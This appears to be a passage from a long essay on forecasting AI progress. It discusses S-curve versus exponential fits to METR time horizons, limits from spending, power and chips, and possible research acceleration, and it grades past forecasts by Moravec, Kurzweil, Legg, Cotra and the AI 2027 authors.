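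S-curves fitted too early also tend to level off too soon and too low. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted the curve as cases came in, and the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. The review *Forecasting: theory and practice* likewise reports that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and it advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. One published forecast from July 2020 put total COVID-19 infections at 14 million, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

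Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and estimated its midpoint as June 6, 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased toward the S-curve, as they partly acknowledge, because they fitted it to minimize errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon.

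Their midpoint implies a ceiling of around four hours, because a logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, and GPT-5, which came out two months later, had a horizon of 137 minutes. METR had already measured about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 by January 2026, a month before the paper appeared. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticize METR's method on other grounds, reproduced its chart up to May 2026 and still found an exponential increase.

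Ge and colleagues make a better argument with their second model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. A series of overlapping S-curves can look exponential for a long time, as Kurzweil argued about successive computing technologies. But in their proof, growth slows as each component levels off and stops once the last one has. An exponential trend can therefore continue only if new breakthroughs keep arriving, and the trend line gives no information about the next one. Ge and colleagues don't claim to know when growth will end, and they describe continued exponential progress as plausible.

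### Inputs that cannot keep growing

A steady trend may depend on inputs that must keep growing. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed this for Moore's law in a 2020 paper. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year.

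An eighteen-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. Density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so the effort needed doubled with roughly every five doublings of density. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, the time for density to double would have risen from two years to four within about 15 years. To see this slowdown coming, a forecaster would have had to track the number of researchers as well as chip density.

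Spending has a more obvious limit. A budget of $1 trillion a year that doubles annually reaches $128 trillion after seven years, more than the whole world produced in 2023. Large cloud companies are already close to this starting budget and growth rate. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that nine of them will spend $957 billion on capital investments in 2026, 106% more than in 2025. TrendForce expects growth to slow to 60% in 2027.

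| Limit on yearly spending | Years after 2026 at 106% growth | Years after 2026 at 60% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of world output ($2.3 trillion) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 10% of world output ($11.7 trillion) | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| All world output ($117 trillion) | 6.7 | 10.2 |

Nobody knows what share of GDP is realistic, but the choice of share changes the date by only a few years. Past investment booms suggest a low share. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes a Brookings paper whose central case has the United States spending $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That spending would average 3.63% of GDP a year, already a larger share than in two earlier infrastructure booms.

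If the nine companies' investment roughly represents this spending, they will have spent $1.4 trillion of the total by the end of 2026. The remaining $8.9 trillion comes to about $1.5 trillion a year, which is what TrendForce expects for 2027. Annual spending in the Brookings scenario could then barely grow after 2027. This comparison is rough because the nine companies include four Chinese ones and spend some of the money on things other than AI. Spending also grows faster than computing when equipment gets more expensive, and *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes part of the rise in budgets to higher equipment prices.

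Power and chip supply may stop the growth of training runs before money does. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single run could be by 2030 under several constraints. The dates below assume that the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025.

| Constraint | Largest possible run | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Early 2029 |
| Chip production | About 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Early 2030 |
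| Delays in moving data within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | Late 2030 to early 2033 |

The last constraint is the closest to a physical limit, because the steps of a training run have to happen in order and signals take time to travel. The other two depend on how much companies build, and Epoch AI made its estimates before the investment of 2026. Companies that train more efficiently, as Anthropic apparently does, would also reach the limits later.

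### How slower compute growth would delay capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown in compute would do to time horizons:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, and compute is what limits the number of experiments.
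3. Both compute and time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019.
4. The growth rate of the horizon must therefore be proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. Within each family, the horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same line on a log scale, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest models.

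Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They estimated that the slowdown would delay a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability. Their dates are already too late, because they assumed horizons double every seven months. The next table applies their rule to the faster doubling time of 4.3 months, starting from a one-week horizon in November 2026 and changing compute growth at the start of 2028.

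| Compute growth from 2028 | Horizon doubling time | One-year horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year, as now | 4.3 months | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 2.2x a year (half the rate on a log scale) | 8.6 months | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 1.49x a year (spending stops growing) | 17 months | Mid-2031 | Mid-2036 |

The slowdown matters more for distant milestones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it starts. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI requires a ten-year horizon has to account for limits that begin to slow growth in 2029, while one who thinks a one-year horizon is enough can almost ignore them.

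### Reasons a trend can bend upward

The second step of that argument rules out the possibility that AI that does research can speed up progress even when compute grows slowly. This can happen if progress is limited by researchers' labor as well as by compute. METR has already measured an acceleration of this kind at Anthropic.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why such a change could be abrupt. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. In an invented example, humans contribute 100 units of research and AI contributes 1, and human effort grows 4% a year while AI effort grows tenfold. Total effort grows by about 5% in the year before this starting point, 13% in the first year after it, 83% in the second, and more than fivefold in the third. Someone watching only the total would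 see an almost steady trend until about two years before the fivefold increase began.

More research effort speeds up progress only if new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Tadepalli expresses this as a rate of return, the number of doublings in AI's research labor that result from one doubling of cumulative research. Compute and human researchers stay fixed. Above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and below 1, it slows. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency gains is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52:

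- At 0.45, each doubling of cumulative research eventually cuts the growth rate by about a third.
- At 1.07, it raises the growth rate by about 5%.
- At 2.52, it nearly triples the growth rate.

AI must also become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for expanding that share, so efficiency is probably the tighter constraint.

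Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite, that experimental compute determines everything. The truth is probably in between, and the forecast depends heavily on where. Genewein and colleagues expect some friction to eventually end any acceleration that AI researchers produce, giving another S-curve, but say that nobody knows when.

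A possible slowdown and a possible acceleration may leave the median date unchanged, but they make both early and late dates more likely. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and has to rise a millionfold, which takes 5.1 years. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the growth rate halves on a log scale after two years and a one-in-four chance that it doubles. The median is still 5.1 years, but the wait becomes 8.2 years in the slow case and 3.6 in the fast one. The slowdown shifts the date more than the acceleration does because the slower rate applies for longer.

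### Whether extrapolation needs a causal account

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the better forecasting method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time. It included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions, so there was no trend in those abilities to extend. Some critics go further and conclude that a trend line is worthless unless the forecaster can explain what causes it.

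For such tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP of search. AI developers had used perhaps 10³⁰ FLOP at most by early 2025, and Erdil expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the required amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ FLOP on a log scale, that growth would cover 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of success by 2030. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

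The calculation helps show that human-level AI soon is not absurd, but it still relies on extrapolation. The thousandfold growth is itself an extrapolated trend, and the even spread over 15 orders of magnitude reflects ignorance. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029, which Erdil calls perhaps the most famous example of this kind of reasoning, also needed Moore's law to turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date.

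Farmer and Lafond's results are the best evidence that unexplained trends can be useful for forecasting. Their method used no information about why any cost had fallen, yet its errors were predictable. Experts who know the causes can do worse. For several decades, their forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond suspect that shared information, herding and vested interests bias experts, but they did not systematically test expert forecasts against their own method, and they recommend using both.

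In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of five hours, and extending METR's 4.3-month doubling time from there would have given about 35 hours a year later. By then, the best models could do tasks that take about a working week. The simple trend was therefore closer than Cotra's forecast, but this is only one case over one year.

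Adding a cause to the model may not improve forecasts much either. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, at least partly because manufacturers learn by producing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on Wright's law were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

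While production grows steadily, time and cumulative production rise together, so forecasts based on either should be similar. When production growth changes, the forecasts diverge, and it matters which one drives the trend. Likewise, as long as AI compute grows fivefold a year, extending time horizons directly gives much the same date as modeling their dependence on compute. If budgets stop growing in 2028, only the second method can predict how the trend will change. A causal account is therefore most useful for judging when a trend will end, and adds less to a forecast of the next year or two.

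### Matching the horizon to the record

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rule for how far to extend a trend. For a forecast horizon h and a record of length m, shocks contribute h to the squared error and the uncertain slope contributes h²/m. The two contributions are equal when the horizon is as long as the record.

| Horizon compared with the record | Increase in typical error from the uncertain slope |
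|---|---|
| One third as long | 15% |
| Equally long | 41% |
| Three times as long | 100% |

A forecaster who extends a trend by up to a third of the length of its record can take the slope almost as given and concentrate on the shocks. A forecast that extends the trend by up to the full length of the record is still useful if it includes a range. Beyond that, the slope is the main source of error, and the forecaster should present the result as a scenario rather than a date.

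A trend's record should start at its last clear change. The population formula that failed in November 2026 was based on almost two thousand years of data, but population growth had stopped following it in the late 1960s. Most AI data series are short when counted from their last clear change.

| Series | Record since the last clear change | Extend no further than |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 9 months | August 2027 |
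| Epoch Capabilities Index | 26 months | Early 2029 |
| METR's time horizons | Almost 4 years | Late 2030 |
| Training compute | Almost 7 years | Late 2033 |

A known limit can shorten these horizons further. The historical data on training compute would justify a forecast to 2033, but at fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would reach the limit Epoch AI estimates for electricity supply in early 2029. A forecaster who extends the trend past that year should explain where the extra power would come from.

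## How earlier trend-based forecasts turned out

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg each extended a computing trend by two or three decades, so their hardware forecasts are now old enough to check. Most of their dates for human-level AI have not yet passed.

### Scoring a forecast fairly

A forecast like Moravec's should be judged separately on the trend and on the claim that human-level AI will follow. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the brain's speed at 10 trillion operations per second. "If this rate of improvement were to continue," he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The wiki page *Moore's Law* notes that computers reached his 2010 level in 2008 and asks why human-level AI did not exist in 2010, although Moravec's sentence was a forecast about hardware.

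Whoever scores a forecast should also set the criteria before knowing the outcome. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into checkable claims, such as AI doing AI research with virtually no human help, and set a deadline of July 2027. It also worked out that, if Anthropic was right, research engineers would work five times as fast by September 2026 and AI would fully automate their work that December. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup of research labor is correct, Anthropic has passed the fivefold milestone.

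Redwood Research gave the forecast a 6% chance and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. The Brier score, a standard way to grade such probabilities, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. Anthropic scores 0.25 either way, while Redwood Research scores 0.004 if powerful AI does not arrive by the deadline and 0.88 if it does. One miss is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster who gave even odds.

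How accurate past forecasts look can depend on which ones are graded. The annual State of AI Report grades all of its own one-year forecasts. Of the 69 from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, which is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partly right forecasts get half credit. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead grades the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 came true. Extreme predictions attract attention, so a low score is unsurprising. A reader in a discussion at Astral Codex Ten showed the opposite bias, defending trend extrapolation by citing Moore's law, US GDP and solar panels, trends that are famous partly because they lasted.

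Three of the ledger's four misses were predictions that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce. Under yes-or-no grading, a prediction that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never comes true. A better scorecard also records the delay. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, as *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does.

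### The best-known forecasts

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

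Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive. His most likely year was 2025, his mean was 2028, and his 90% range was 2018 to 2036. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported this forecast under a headline that gave only the year 2025.

In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was just after 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made the most recent forecast in the table, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

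| Forecast | Trend used | Prediction | Hardware | AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | None, a judgment | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | He set no target | None by 2000, or by late 2026 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing per dollar | Brain-scale computing for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030 | First target met in 2008 | No human-level AI in 2010 | Hardware right, no AI date in this passage |
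| Vinge, 1993 | Hardware progress | Means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Kept improving | Not by 2023 | Missed, though his outer limit is 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Computing per $1,000 | Humanlike robots in the 2020s | Met around 2022 by graphics cards | Not yet | Hardware right, AI open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Computing per $1,000, growing ever faster | AI passes the Turing test by 2029, "Singularity" in 2045 | Well below his curve by 2022 | Dates still ahead | Hardware too fast, AI open |
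| Legg, 2009 | Fastest supercomputers | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025, mean 2028 | First target met two years late | Not in 2025 | Most likely year missed, range open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Computing prices, spending and software | Transformative AI, median just after 2050 | Price forecast about right | Not yet | Software and spending too slow, date open |
| Cotra, 2022 | The same three | Median about 2040 | As above | Not yet | Open |
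| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute and time horizons | Automated coding in early 2027 | Mostly on pace | 70–90% of the predicted pace by August 2026 | Somewhat slow, date open |

By late 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person a week, but it could not yet do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. None of the forecasts listed as open counts as a success by that standard.

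### What the hardware did

Moravec's 1998 forecast depended on $1,000 buying 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. According to Nvidia's specifications, its 2022 RTX 4090 graphics card peaks at about 83 trillion operations per second, or 83 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. The card cost $1,600, a little under $900 in 1997 dollars, so $1,000 in 1997 dollars bought about 94 million MIPS. That is a very good result for a forecast made 24 years earlier, though the price excludes the rest of the computer.

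However, the result depends on counting graphics chips. In 2009, Moravec rated a home computer at 10,000 MIPS, or 10¹⁰ instructions per second, while Legg put a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards at about 10¹³ operations per second, a thousand times as much. Including graphics chips is reasonable because modern AI runs on them, but they reach their peak speeds only on certain kinds of calculation. Moravec's success fits Coefficient Giving's argument that it is easier to predict how much computing a dollar will buy than which type of chip will provide it.

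Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate because he expected the growth rate to keep rising. His formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2022. After adjusting for inflation, the RTX 4090 falls short of this by a factor of about 60. Counting 8-bit operations, which are closer to the simple calculations Kurzweil had in mind, reduces the gap to a factor of about seven. Legg had seen some evidence that growth was accelerating, as Kurzweil claimed, but doubted that the acceleration would last much longer.

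Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. A machine on the TOP500 list first passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. The leader in June 2026 ran at 2.2 × 10¹⁸, about twice as fast as the 2022 machine (TOP500, 2026). Reaching 10²⁰ would take another five and a half doublings, or 22 years at that pace, so the second forecast will almost certainly fail by this measure. Yet 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can together perform about 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, and AI companies were building larger clusters by 2024. TOP500 results don't reflect most of this growth because the test uses 64-bit numbers.

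Cotra's assumption about computing prices was close to Epoch AI's later estimates. Her errors about software progress and spending were far larger, and both made her forecast too late. The hardware record is therefore weak evidence for the whole method, because software and spending now drive most of the growth in effective compute.

### Thresholds and the missing algorithms

Compute thresholds for human-level AI have a much weaker record. Supercomputers have passed Moravec's 1988 brain estimate, and training runs have passed Cotra's lifetime threshold, without producing human-level AI. One explanation in *Moore's Law* is that Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind and left out the much larger amount needed to train one. His estimate for running a mind was about a hundredth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second attributed to Cotra, a difference that would delay a forecast by only a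 few years.

Even when someone builds human-level AI, forecasters will learn only how much computing was enough with one set of algorithms, and that amount may be more than necessary.

Legg wrote in 2009 that computing power was unlikely to hold AI back any longer and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years, one or more of several methods, including deep belief networks, would do roughly the job of the brain's cortex. The Transformer, invented eight years later, was not on his list, but it supports his general expectation about learned models. In 2011 he predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language. No single system had all of these abilities by the end of 2019.

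The researcher Carl Shulman also objected to the confidence of Legg's 2009 post, asking how Legg could put 90% of his probability into an 18-year window when other well-informed people disagreed with him. That window runs until 2036, so Legg may still be right. But overconfidence is common in this field. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for 90% ranges on AI's progress by 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them.

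### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The share among non-experts was similar, at 13 of 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer dates in that range. They found no support for the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

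Armstrong and Sotala also reported that current expert predictions looked like the 15 that had already failed. This is weak evidence against the newer predictions, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012 and so every prediction whose date had passed was a failure. The data could show that people were still predicting human-level AI a similar number of years ahead, but not whether the newer predictions were any better. Both men had worked for institutes concerned with the risks of advanced AI, though their finding did not favor early dates over late ones. They concluded that people should be much less certain about all such dates.

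Following the same forecaster over time is a better way to test the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. If the joke holds for someone, their predicted date should move one year later every year. Moravec fits this pattern. In 1998 he expected humanlike machines in the 2020s, and in 2009 he thought they were still 20 or 30 years off. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 since 1999, so the time remaining has shrunk from thirty years to three. By his 2009 post, Legg had been predicting roughly 2025 for about ten years. He has since split the target in two. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave even odds by 2028 for AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and expected AI with the full range of human abilities three to six years later. If only the first kind exists in 2028, the accuracy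 of his original forecast will depend on what he meant in 2009 by "roughly human level".

### Grading AI 2027

Most old forecasts gave a date and little else. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, described what should happen every few months, so readers could start checking it within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own work by calculating a pace for each measure, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65.

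The individual results varied widely:

- Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, reached 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- A $500 billion valuation for the leading company came in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the authors had published, which contained an error.

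The overall figure depends on how the graders average the predictions. Combining them within each category first gives 58–66%, while using the individual predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second method gives compute nearly half the weight because seven of the 15 predictions concerned it, and compute was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because they wanted to track capability.

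In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. They disclosed that they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the poor result on SWE-bench no longer counted. This makes the two estimates hard to compare, and the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. They also admitted several clear misses. The Chinese government had not, as far as they knew, merged the country's AI projects, and AI companies' security was weaker than in the scenario. Their biggest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which had barely risen in the survey they used.

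Such grades can be fragile, as the measure of how much AI speeds up AI research shows. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the pace on this measure was only 17% because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster predicts a rise from 1.2x to 1.4x in a year, then learns that the true rise was from 1.05x to 1.2x. Measured against the original starting point, there was no progress, although the speedup grew almost as much as predicted. The measure scored among the worst in February, but by November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This change was mainly due to new evidence from one company.

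These authors have an obvious interest in the result, and they use the pace to update their own forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's pace, they would expect an automated coder in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. They also expected a pace somewhat below 100% when they wrote the scenario, since their median forecasts were later than 2027.

### Forecasts over one or two years

Short-term forecasts give more evidence because many of them can already be checked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which 421 people predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025. These are some of the results.

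| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

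The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole. Revenue was the largest underestimate, partly because the survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true value was about $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19 billion, which was still too low.

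AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI wrote the analysis with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so both the respondents and the scorers leaned toward early dates. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant, so accuracy over one year was little help in deciding whose longer forecast to believe.

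In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' AI forecasts over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

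Most forecasters expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Todd's August 2025 forecasts also mostly underestimated progress. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. His only likely overestimate was revenue, for which his median forecast was $225 billion.

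Todd attributes his errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He therefore often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also mostly agreed with other forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and they were right.

He has a stake in the result too, because he argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. His verdict on company leaders is also more generous than the ledger's, largely because he gives credit for predictions that come true late. Most of his evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, when progress was unusually fast, so anyone who expected rapid progress would have scored well.

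The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes a similar error in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but a Google DeepMind system reached that standard in 2025.

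In an earlier survey, 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that overall they had been neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Researchers may have become worse at forecasting when progress sped up, or mathematics may have been their weakest subject.

### How many independent tests there have been

The table has nine rows but far fewer independent tests. Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg all relied on the same long improvement in computing, and Kurzweil took some of his data from Moravec, so their hardware forecasts are better described as several readings of one trend than as separate successes.

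There is even less evidence about timing. Only the dates that Good and Vinge gave have clearly passed, and both were too early. The other forecasts all depend on the same event, which has not happened. If human-level AI arrived in 2028, Moravec's 1998 forecast, Kurzweil's and Legg's would all look good, and Vinge's outer limit would hold, but one event would account for all of these successes. The short-range forecasts are more numerous but not independent either, because most of them cover the same two years and the same few models set the scores on nearly every benchmark.

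The next deadline is July 2027, which Redwood Research set for Anthropic's prediction. Kurzweil's Turing test prediction comes due in 2029, and Vinge's outer limit is 2030.
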